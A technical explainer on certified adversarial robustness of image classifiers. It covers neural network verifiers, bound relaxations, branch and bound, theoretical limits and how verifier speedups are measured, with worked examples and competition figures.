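# Certified adversarial robustness: how much tighter verifiers gain, and what it takes to show it

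## Robustness certificates and the programs that produce them

An image classifier is a neural network that turns pixel values into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can switch the prediction even when a person sees no difference, and an input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Attack programs search for adversarial examples, usually by following the gradient of the scores. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at that input. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

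A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit on how much the input may change, and tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the prediction. A successful proof is a robustness certificate for that one input. Brix and colleagues count dozens of papers on the subject every year, many of which propose both a new method and new benchmarks. The typical claim is that a new verifier computes tighter bounds, finishes sooner or proves more cases than its predecessors. How much such a claim matters depends on what a bound is, what a verifier does when its bound is too loose, and how many inputs still lack an answer.

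### What a verifier has to prove

A perturbation radius ε (epsilon) usually means that each value of an input x can move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others. The permitted inputs form a box around x, called a ball in the maximum norm because the largest single change determines whether a point is inside it. For an ordinary 8-bit image, ε = 2/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change by up to two brightness steps. The network is locally robust at x if it predicts the correct class everywhere in the box. A certificate applies only to that box, so another image needs its own certificate.

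For a rival class, the margin at a point is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The rival never wins or ties inside the box exactly when the smallest margin in the box is positive, and the network is robust when this holds for every rival. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that finding this minimum exactly is NP-complete in general, so every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

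Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be at or below the true minimum. A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. One bound is tighter than another if it is closer to the true minimum, and tightness matters because it turns some negative bounds positive.

A verifier can prove the property (verified), find an adversarial example in the box (falsified), or run out of time before doing either (undecided). The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and its vocabulary is now common in the field. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related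 instances. Competition reports also use two terms from logic solvers, SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if the property holds.

The tables in those reports use "verified" for any definite answer, whether a proof or a counterexample. This causes confusion, and "solved" is a clearer word for the total. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), a verifier developed by a team based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 3,164 verified instances in the main track, of which 1,982 are proofs and 1,182 are counterexamples.

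A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given unlimited time. With a limit of 100 seconds, a complete verifier still leaves some instances undecided. An incomplete verifier may stop within a second at a lower bound of −0.01 and have no way to tighten it. Both kinds can be sound. Soundness is a property of the method, and a program that implements a sound method may still contain errors.

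Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee of another sort. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do not certify the original network. They certify a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the network predicts most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the smoothed classifier is robust within the Euclidean distance

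R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. In practice the probabilities have to come from sampling. In the procedure that *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) summarises, a first batch of noisy copies picks out the likely top class, and a second batch gives a lower limit on its probability that holds with a chosen confidence. A smoothing certificate can thus be wrong with a small, known probability. A deterministic verifier leaves the network as it is, and its proofs carry no sampling error.

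### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Both are 0 at the point under test, and the radius is 1, so each ranges from −1 to 1. Two hidden neurons compute

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 2.

Each neuron then applies a ReLU, the function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Call the results a₁ and a₂. The score of class A is a₂, and the score of class B is a₁ + 0.5. At the point (0, 0) the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the network predicts A. The property to prove is that the margin

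m = a₂ − a₁ − 0.5

stays positive over the whole square.

The attempt that needs the least computation uses interval bounds, which are computed by passing a range of values through each layer. The sum z₁ lies between −2 and 2, so a₁ lies between 0 and 2. Both z₂ and a₂ lie between 1 and 3. The worst combination, a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 2, gives m ≥ 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't settle whether the property holds. But that combination cannot occur, because a₂ = 1 requires x₁ = −1, which makes x₁ + x₂ at most 0 and a₁ = 0. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it doesn't track the two neurons' shared dependence on x₁.

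Linear bounds keep the link. In CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, two straight lines enclose each neuron, and the final bound is a linear function of the inputs. Neuron 2 never goes negative on the square, so its ReLU changes nothing and a₂ = x₁ + 2 exactly. Neuron 1 is unstable, meaning that its input can take either sign. If l and u are the lower and upper limits of that input, CROWN uses

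αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for some slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the origin. Together they form a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the neuron can take and some it cannot. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the curve. Later versions search for the best α by gradient ascent.

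The sign in front of a neuron decides which line applies. The margin contains −a₁, so the worst case is a large a₁, and the upper line is the one to use. With l = −2 and u = 2 it reads a₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. Substituting this gives

m ≥ (x₁ + 2) − 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.5 = 0.5 + x₁/2 − x₂/2.

A linear function takes its minimum over a square at a corner, here x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, where its value is −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1.5, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness.

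Bound propagation means computing output bounds by passing intervals or lines through the layers. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. In a deeper network, the limits l and u of each later neuron come from the same kind of bounds, so loose bounds in an early layer widen the ranges in later layers and make the lines there looser.

The hand-worked bound is loose because of an error at the corner (−1, 1). The real network has z₁ = 0 and a₁ = 0 there, so its margin is 0.5. The relaxation permits a₁ = 1, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.5 and −0.5. A better α cannot reduce this error, since the bound does not use the lower line. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, a triangle that verifiers handle with linear programming, has the same upper line and also gives −0.5.

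A split does repair it. Branch and bound divides an undecided problem into subproblems, bounds each one, and keeps dividing those that remain open. Splitting on the sign of z₁ gives two cases:

- If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and m = 1.5 − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
- If z₁ < 0, then a₁ = 0 and m = x₁ + 1.5, which is again at least 0.5.

Neither case needs a relaxation any more. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds, and 0.5 is the true minimum. Repeating the same three calculations with the radius as an unknown gives the largest radius each method can certify.

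| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Early papers often reported tightness in this second form. Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each method could certify and averaged it over 100 test images. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average rose from 0.00134 with the earlier method Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN. This 26% gain came entirely from a better proof, since the network was the same.

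A verifier could also split the input square instead of the neuron. Splitting at x₁ = 0 gives a bound of about 0.17 on the right half and −0.17 on the left. The left half needs a second split, at x₁ = −0.5, before every bound is positive. This is very little extra work with two inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the computation needed for input splits grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers for images therefore mostly split neurons, while input splits suit problems with few inputs, such as checking a controller with a handful of state variables.

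### From attack to time limit

Practical verifiers apply these tools in order of how much computation they need. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The first step is an attack, in which projected gradient descent starts from many points in the box, moves each one towards a smaller margin, and puts it back into the box whenever it leaves. If any point reaches a violation, the run ends. For the small network above, with a radius of 1.6, the attack could find a violation at (−1.6, 0), where class B wins by 0.5 to 0.4.

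If the attack fails, the verifier runs bound propagation once, without splits. A positive bound proves robustness and ends the run. Otherwise, branch and bound starts from the neuron ranges computed in this pass and continues until every subproblem has a positive bound, a counterexample is found, or the budget runs out. Li and colleagues also repeat the search for counterexamples inside the subproblems, because a smaller region can be easier to search.

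The time limit matters because each split replaces one subproblem with two, so a network with k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Graphics processors help because they can bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once. Linear programming gives fairly tight bounds, but it is slow and parallelises badly, so it makes poor use of this hardware. Xu and colleagues built a much faster verifier by replacing most of the linear programming with propagated linear bounds and optimised slopes. Their bounds could even be tighter than those from linear programming, because optimising the slopes also improves the ranges of intermediate neurons, which a linear programme has to treat as fixed.

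In every design of this kind, a tighter bound closes a subproblem sooner and avoids all the splits beneath it, but it takes longer to compute and the verifier has to compute it many times. A verifier with tighter bounds can therefore solve fewer instances within the time limit. Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with three intermediate layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the ranges after a split can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored linear bounds on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. At 10 seconds each, a verifier that took subproblems one at a time would get through ten in a 100-second limit. Existing verifiers therefore tend to compute the ranges once, at the start, and accept looser bounds.

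Simple bound propagation also has a logical gap. After a split, it replaces the neuron with its active or inactive form but still minimises over the whole box, without applying the condition that created the case. This did not affect the hand-worked example, because 1.5 − x₂ and x₁ + 1.5 are both at least 0.5 everywhere on the square. In larger networks, two splits can contradict each other. The subproblem then contains no inputs, but its bound may still be negative. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete, even after it has split every neuron, and that it becomes complete if a linear programme detects the empty cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) instead includes the split conditions in the bound propagation.

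### How many inputs a better verifier can win

When a verifier runs on a whole test set, each input lands in exactly one of four groups:

misclassified + falsified + verified + undecided = 100% of the test set.

Misclassified inputs are those the network gets wrong before any perturbation. Standard accuracy is the share of inputs in the other three groups. Certified accuracy is the share in the verified group alone, which contains the inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the given radius.

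A new verifier can raise certified accuracy only by verifying inputs that were previously undecided, so the gain cannot exceed the undecided share. Misclassified inputs stay misclassified because the verifier does not change the network, and falsified inputs cannot be verified because they have known counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues publish the figures needed to fill in the identity for six image classifiers, all trained with certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test inputs per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. They report standard accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts. The falsified share below is calculated by subtraction and assumes that no misclassified input timed out, which is safe to assume because a misclassified input is its own counterexample. TinyImageNet is a harder image set with 200 classes, and CNN-7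 is a convolutional network that comes in a standard and a wide version.

| Data and radius | Network | Misclassified | Falsified | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 14.63% | 10.76% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 42.26% | 21.82% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
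| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 58.79% | 11.04% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 58.11% | 9.53% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The room for improvement differs about tenfold between rows. At radius 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 1.3 percentage points to either network. At 2/255, the wide network could gain up to 14.3 points, from 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network has higher certified accuracy now but can reach no more than 72.62%. It is therefore still unclear which of the two is more robust, and a better verifier or a longer time limit could reverse their order. These upper limits are optimistic, because some of the undecided inputs surely have adversarial examples that nobody has found. If half of them did, the wide network would gain about seven points.

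The identity holds for a complete test set but not for a selected subset. The competition drew a benchmark of 60 instances from the same six networks, ten per network, and three of each ten came from the timeouts. Timeouts were therefore 30% of the benchmark, compared with 4.99% of the original 60,000 runs. α,β-CROWN had settled the other 70% within its 1,000-second limit, so a verifier that solved all 60 instances would improve on it by 30 percentage points, but the gain in certified accuracy on the full test sets, averaged over the six networks, could not exceed five points.

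## What theory says a tighter bound can gain

The undecided share limits how much a better verifier can gain on a particular network. Complexity theory and the study of relaxations show limits that apply to whole classes of verifiers, however well they are implemented. These broader limits explain why verifiers combine loose bounds with splitting, and they lead to a simple condition that a tighter bound must meet to save time.

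### Hard in the worst case

A network without ReLUs would be easy to verify, because the problem reduces to a linear programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that adding ReLUs makes verifying even simple properties NP-complete.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three true-or-false statements is true, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause hold. Each variable becomes an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the values of the three statements in a clause, then

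1 − ReLU(1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. The output adds up these values, so with n clauses it can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was exact and always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast relaxation must therefore give a bound more than, say, ten times the true maximum on some networks.

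These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular trained network may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Trying every combination of ReLU states would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases for each network. The verifier still proved several properties, because it never had to split many of the ReLUs into separate cases. An instance with ten unstable neurons has at most 1,024 cases, however large the network is.

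*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hardness of verification does not always depend on weights that line up exactly. An adversary picks a network, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight. Under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier has an expected run time that grows only polynomially for every starting network. This holds even with a single hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs. The proof encodes a version of 3-SAT in which the gap between "yes" and "no" grows with the number of clauses, and the combined effect of the noise is too small to close that gap. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The adversary still chooses the starting network, and training is a very different way of choosing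 one.

### The triangle and the barrier

The tightest convex relaxation of an unstable ReLU, if the verifier looks only at the neuron's own input z and output a, is the triangle

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where l and u are again the lower and upper limits of z. Unlike CROWN, which has to pick a single lower line, the triangle keeps both lower edges. The largest error of the upper line occurs at z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 and the line gives u|l|/(u + |l|). For the unstable neuron in the hand-worked network, with limits −2 and 2, this is 1, which was the whole gap in that example. With limits −1 and 1 it would be 0.5, and with −0.1 and 2 it would be less than 0.1. Tighter ranges therefore pay twice, since they make some neurons stable and reduce the error at the rest.

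*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts most of the fast verifiers of the time, which relax neurons one at a time, into one framework. Each method keeps the linear layers exact, encloses each nonlinear layer between a convex lower function and a concave upper function, and minimises the margin over the resulting set, exactly or approximately. For ReLU networks, no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation applied to every neuron, using the tightest input ranges that the triangle relaxation itself can supply.

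Some earlier verifiers work with the true ReLU instead of a relaxation. They attach a penalty to each constraint of the problem and search for the penalties that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound this dual approach can give is the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

The experiments tested where the barrier lies in practice by computing the best relaxation exactly. This takes two linear programmes for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and the verifier must finish each layer before starting the next. A final linear programme for each rival class then bounds the margin. A network with 200 hidden neurons needs about 400 linear programmes per image, and large networks can have millions of neurons. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

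The comparison ranged from a fast greedy bound to an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. The table shows the share of MNIST test images (handwritten digits) that each method failed to prove robust, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column, calculated from these shares, shows how much of the gap between the greedy bound and the exact answer the best relaxation closed. Where the exact solver ran out of time, we know only a range for the exact answer.

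| Training | Radius | Greedy bound | Best relaxation | Exact answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 28% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 41.67% | 37.50% | 36.33% | 78% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 95% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 87.89% | 83.62% | 83.17% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% | 18–26% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% | 18–37% |

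The barrier is clear on the last two networks, where even the best relaxation left more than 60% of the images without a proof, although at least half of all the images were robust. Results were more mixed on the networks with certified training. The relaxation closed nearly the whole gap at the two largest radii, but the networks at those radii misclassify 39% and 68% of the images before any perturbation. At radius 0.1, where the network is accurate, most of the gap remained.

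Salman and colleagues conclude that better relaxations of single neurons do not help significantly. That is fair if judged by the distance to the exact answer, but the best relaxation raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points on the normally trained network. This gain is larger than the entire undecided share of most of the networks in the 2026 competition data, although the greedy bound was a weak starting point by later standards. The "barrier" is the point where progress has to stop, and there can be a good deal of room for improvement before it.

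A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten images per data set. For normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius. The attack gives only an upper limit on the true radius, so some of this difference may come from attacks that failed to find the nearest adversarial example.

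The barrier also applies to CROWN with optimised slopes. Xu and colleagues had compared this method only with linear programmes that kept the neuron ranges fixed. Salman and colleagues recomputed every range in their experiment, and optimising slopes alone cannot improve on the resulting bounds. It can, however, get close to the barrier with little computation.

### Ways past it

The barrier applies only to methods that bound each neuron's output by its own input z. The hand-worked network shows how much can depend on that restriction. Its unstable neuron computes a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the triangle left the margin with a lower bound of −0.5. But x₂ is never more than 1, so x₁ + x₂ is never more than 1 + x₁, and 1 + x₁ is never negative. It follows that

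a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁.

Putting this into the margin gives m ≥ (x₁ + 2) − (1 + x₁) − 0.5 = 0.5. This is the true minimum, and the proof needs no split. The triangle cannot contain the inequality because the triangle depends on the inputs only through their sum x₁ + x₂, which is 0 at both the corner (−1, 1) and the centre (0, 0).

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), build a verifier on inequalities of this type. They still relax one neuron at a time, but over all its inputs. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the verifier finds useful ones as it needs them. On a public set of test networks, their fast bound-propagation version proved robustness in more cases than the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

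Other verifiers relax several neurons together. Suppose p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the same square. Separate triangles give p ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and q ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding these gives p + q ≤ 2 + x₁, which allows a sum of 3. Relaxing the neurons jointly gives p + q ≤ 1 + x₁, so the sum is at most 2, which is exact. The separate triangles give a looser bound because p and q reach their individual maxima at different corners.

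The verifier kPoly introduced joint relaxations for groups of at most k unstable neurons in a layer, and the later verifier PRIMA also uses them. The bounds get tighter as k grows, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. For example, 1,000 unstable neurons form 499,500 pairs. In practice a verifier has to select some of the groups, and how tight its bounds are depends on which ones it selects.

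Both kinds of inequality are cutting planes, a technique from integer programming. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every input of the real network but excludes part of the relaxation. In the first example, a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ excludes the impossible point x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, a₁ = 1, which caused the loose bound. Cuts can also link neurons in different layers. Only experiments can show how many more instances cuts let a verifier solve.

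Splitting gets past the barrier differently, by removing the relaxation. If the verifier enforces the split conditions, splitting every unstable neuron gives the exact answer for any network. Several theorems show that the better relaxations have no such guarantee.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

Unlike the experiments, the theorems are about whether, for a given function, there is any network that computes it and for which a given relaxation returns the exact range. If there is none, no choice of weights can make the relaxation exact for that function.

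Interval bounds can be loose even for a network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Linear bounds give the correct maximum here, because the triangle relaxation bounds the two terms from above by (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that for some functions of this simple kind, no choice of network makes interval bounds exact.

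Baader and colleagues extended the question to the other common relaxations in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). For functions of one input, both the triangle and the looser linear bounds of DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN, can be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function, but the triangle is exact for exponentially more of the networks that compute such a function. Relaxations over several neurons can be exact for every continuous piecewise-linear function of one input, convex or not, and need only one layer.

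Single-neuron relaxations such as the triangle cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through one such network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. The joint relaxation used in kPoly also gives 1.5, whatever the group size, because the network has only one unstable neuron and so no others to group it with. Including the neuron's inputs in the relaxation, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do, lowers the bound to 1.

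Mao and colleagues prove that a convex relaxation can be inexact even if it treats all the neurons in a layer jointly and computes the tightest convex set for the layer, however much computation that takes. In their counterexample, the first layer's two outputs, u₁ and u₂, can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair of outputs the first layer can produce. At (1, 1) it is 0, so no convex relaxation that works layer by layer can give a lower bound above 0.

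Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. The same holds for relaxations that span several layers, as long as they cover less than the full depth of the network. Unlike NP-hardness, this limit does not depend on computing time or unproved assumptions. A relaxation with unlimited computing resources would still fail, because it fills in the space between points that the network can reach.

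There is a positive theorem too. For every network, another network exists that computes the same function on the given inputs and for which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction appends a few layers that clip the output to its true range, so anyone who wanted to build it would first have to know the answer. What the theorem establishes is that strong relaxations do not restrict which functions a network can represent, and this could matter for certified training. (Training is a separate question anyway, since loose interval bounds often train well.)

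Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more subproblems with the idealised relaxation than with a single-neuron one. It can need far fewer. For a network that computes the largest of d inputs, branch and bound ends with 2^(d−1) subproblems using the single-neuron relaxation, or 1,024 for eleven inputs, but needs only one using the idealised relaxation.

This comparison counts the subproblems needed to compute the exact range, and its rule makes the single-neuron version keep splitting until every neuron is stable. A verifier usually only has to show that a bound lies on the right side of a threshold. With two inputs, the triangle's bound of 1.5 proves that the maximum is below 1.6, so both versions need one subproblem. To prove that the maximum is below 1.2, the triangle version has to split. The benefit of a tighter bound depends on how close the property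 is to failing.

### Subproblems times cost

The run time of branch and bound is roughly

T = N · c,

where N is the number of subproblems that the verifier bounds and c is the average time for each. Suppose that a tighter bound changes these to N′ and c′. The run time falls only if N′ · c′ < N · c, which is the same as

N / N′ > c′ / c.

To reduce total running time, the tighter bound must cut the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it raises the time for each. A bound that takes five times as long per subproblem has to remove more than four fifths of them.

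In the simplest case, every branch of the search closes after the same number of splits, s. The search then ends in 2^s subproblems, for a total of N = 2^(s+1) − 1 including the earlier ones. Saving one split on every branch roughly halves N, so a tighter bound that saves k splits per branch reduces total computation if the ratio of computation per subproblem, c′/c, is below about 2^k.

In an invented example with a time limit of 100 seconds, one bound takes 0.01 seconds per subproblem and a tighter one takes 0.05 seconds. The tighter bound closes each branch four splits sooner on instance A and two splits sooner on instance B.

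| Instance and bound | Splits per branch | Subproblems | Time needed | Result at 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap | 13 | 16,383 | 164 s | undecided |
| A, tighter | 9 | 1,023 | 51 s | verified |
| B, cheap | 12 | 8,191 | 82 s | verified |
| B, tighter | 10 | 2,047 | 102 s | undecided |

On instance A, tighter bounds cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 16 but make each take 5 times as long. The verifier therefore finishes in about a third of the time and proves the instance, which it would otherwise have left undecided. On instance B, tighter bounds cut the number only by a factor of 4. This doesn't make up for the extra time per subproblem, so the verifier leaves undecided an instance it would otherwise have solved.

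In the timings that Zhou and colleagues report, recomputing all the neuron ranges took about 33 times as long per subproblem as re-evaluating stored bounds. At that ratio, in this simple model, full recomputation would have to save more than five splits on every branch to reduce the total running time.

In this model, even a large reduction in subproblems may add few solved instances. Within 100 seconds, the verifier can finish a search with 12 splits per branch using the faster, looser bound, but only 9 using the tighter one. If the tighter bound removes four splits from every branch, it can handle instances that need 13 splits with the looser bound, but not those that need 14. It then reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of 16, but the only additional instances it solves are those that need exactly 13 splits with the looser bound.

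In real searches, some branches close after two splits and others after thirty, and a verifier can save its slower bounds for the branches where they help most. It can also compute a cutting plane once at the start and reuse it in every subproblem. On a graphics processor, c depends on how many subproblems fit into memory together, so a bound that needs more memory can be slower than expected from its operation count.

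None of the theorems gives N, N′ or the number of instances in the narrow band for a given benchmark. The hardness proofs and barrier theorems rely on specially constructed networks, whereas benchmark networks are trained. Salman and colleagues found that, even with the architecture and training method fixed, the best relaxation closed anywhere from 28% to 95% of the gap, depending on the radius. Finding out how many more instances a tighter bound solves requires running both verifiers on them.

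## How speedups and extra verified instances are measured

Running two verifiers on the same instances gives each verifier's answer and run time for every instance. Papers summarize these results in one or two numbers, and the new verifier can look faster or slower than the old one depending on which numbers they report.

### Ten instances, eight measures

Suppose an old and a new verifier run on ten instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On nine instances the old one takes 10 seconds and the new one 12. On the tenth, the old verifier reaches the limit without an answer, while the new one finishes in 100 seconds. The last column below divides the old time by the new one, so a value above 1 favours the new verifier.

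| Measure | Old | New | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved instances | 9 | 10 | – |
| Mean time over the instances each verifier solved | 10 s | 20.8 s | 0.48 |
| Total time on commonly solved instances | 90 s | 108 s | 0.83 |
| Median time | 10 s | 12 s | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean of the ten ratios | – | – | 1.07 |
| Total time, timeout counted as 1,000 s | 1,090 s | 208 s | 5.2 |
| PAR-2, timeout counted as 2,000 s | 209 s | 20.8 s | 10 |
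| PAR-10, timeout counted as 10,000 s | 1,009 s | 20.8 s | 49 |

If a verifier solves one extra instance but takes 20% longer on the other nine, the solved count reflects only the extra instance. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) describes a common refinement: ranking by solved count and using average time only to break ties.

The second row is the most misleading. The new verifier's average rises from 12 to 20.8 seconds because it solved a hard instance, and the average would be lower if it had failed. CHC-COMP, a contest between solvers for a class of logic problems from program verification, averaged times this way, according to its *Competition Report* (2020). It used the average only to break ties between solvers with equal scores. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since two solvers can reach the same score on different instances.

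Comparing the verifiers only on instances that both solved removes this distortion, but it also removes the only instance on which the new verifier did better. Researchers usually design new verifiers to solve instances that older ones cannot, so this measure leaves out much of what the new verifiers are meant to do. It also leaves out every instance that only the old verifier solved.

*Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) notes that solvers for hard combinatorial problems typically have skewed run times, with extremely long runs on some instances. A few such runs dominate the mean run time but hardly affect the median. If a verifier times out on more than half of the instances, we know only that its median time is at least the time limit.

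The geometric mean starts from the ratio r of old to new time on each instance. It multiplies the n ratios and takes the n-th root:

(r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n) = (0.833⁹ · 10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.07.

The arithmetic mean of runtime ratios is unreliable because it depends on which verifier's time is the numerator. Here the old-to-new ratios average 1.75, which makes the old verifier look slower, but the new-to-old ratios average 1.09, which makes the new one look slower. The geometric mean supports the same conclusion either way, because swapping the verifiers only turns 1.07 into 1/1.07.

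In a geometric mean, cutting a run from 2 seconds to 1 counts as much as cutting one from 1,000 seconds to 500. Total time gives long runs much more weight, and a single instance accounts for 1,000 of the old verifier's 1,090 seconds. The total is more useful to someone paying for the whole batch of runs, while the median or geometric mean is more useful to someone who wants to know what happens on a typical instance. All three measures require a decision about the timeout.

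### What a timeout tells you

When the time limit stops a run at 1,000 seconds, the full run might have taken 1,001 seconds or a year. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it gives only a lower bound on the true value. Survival times in a medical trial are censored in the same way for patients who are still alive when the trial ends.

Putting 1,000 seconds into a formula treats this lower bound as a measured time, so the speedup depends on the time limit the experimenter chose. The next table repeats the ten-instance example with other limits, assuming the old verifier would still fail on the tenth instance after 10,000 seconds.

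| Limit | Solved, old and new | Geometric mean | Total time | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 9 and 9 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 200 s | 9 and 10 | 0.91 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 s | 9 and 10 | 1.07 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 s | 9 and 10 | 1.35 | 49 | 97 |

Every row compares the same two programs. With a 50-second timeout, the new verifier looks worse on every speed measure. With a 200-second timeout, the geometric mean and the total favor different verifiers. When only the old verifier times out, the geometric mean and the total are still lower bounds on the speedup that unlimited time would show. When both time out, this is no longer guaranteed, because the ratio on that instance becomes 1,000/1,000 = 1, which moves the geometric mean towards "no difference" regardless of the true speedup.

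PAR-k, the penalised average run time, counts each timeout as k times the limit L:

PAR-k = (sum of the solved run times + k · L · number of timeouts) / number of instances.

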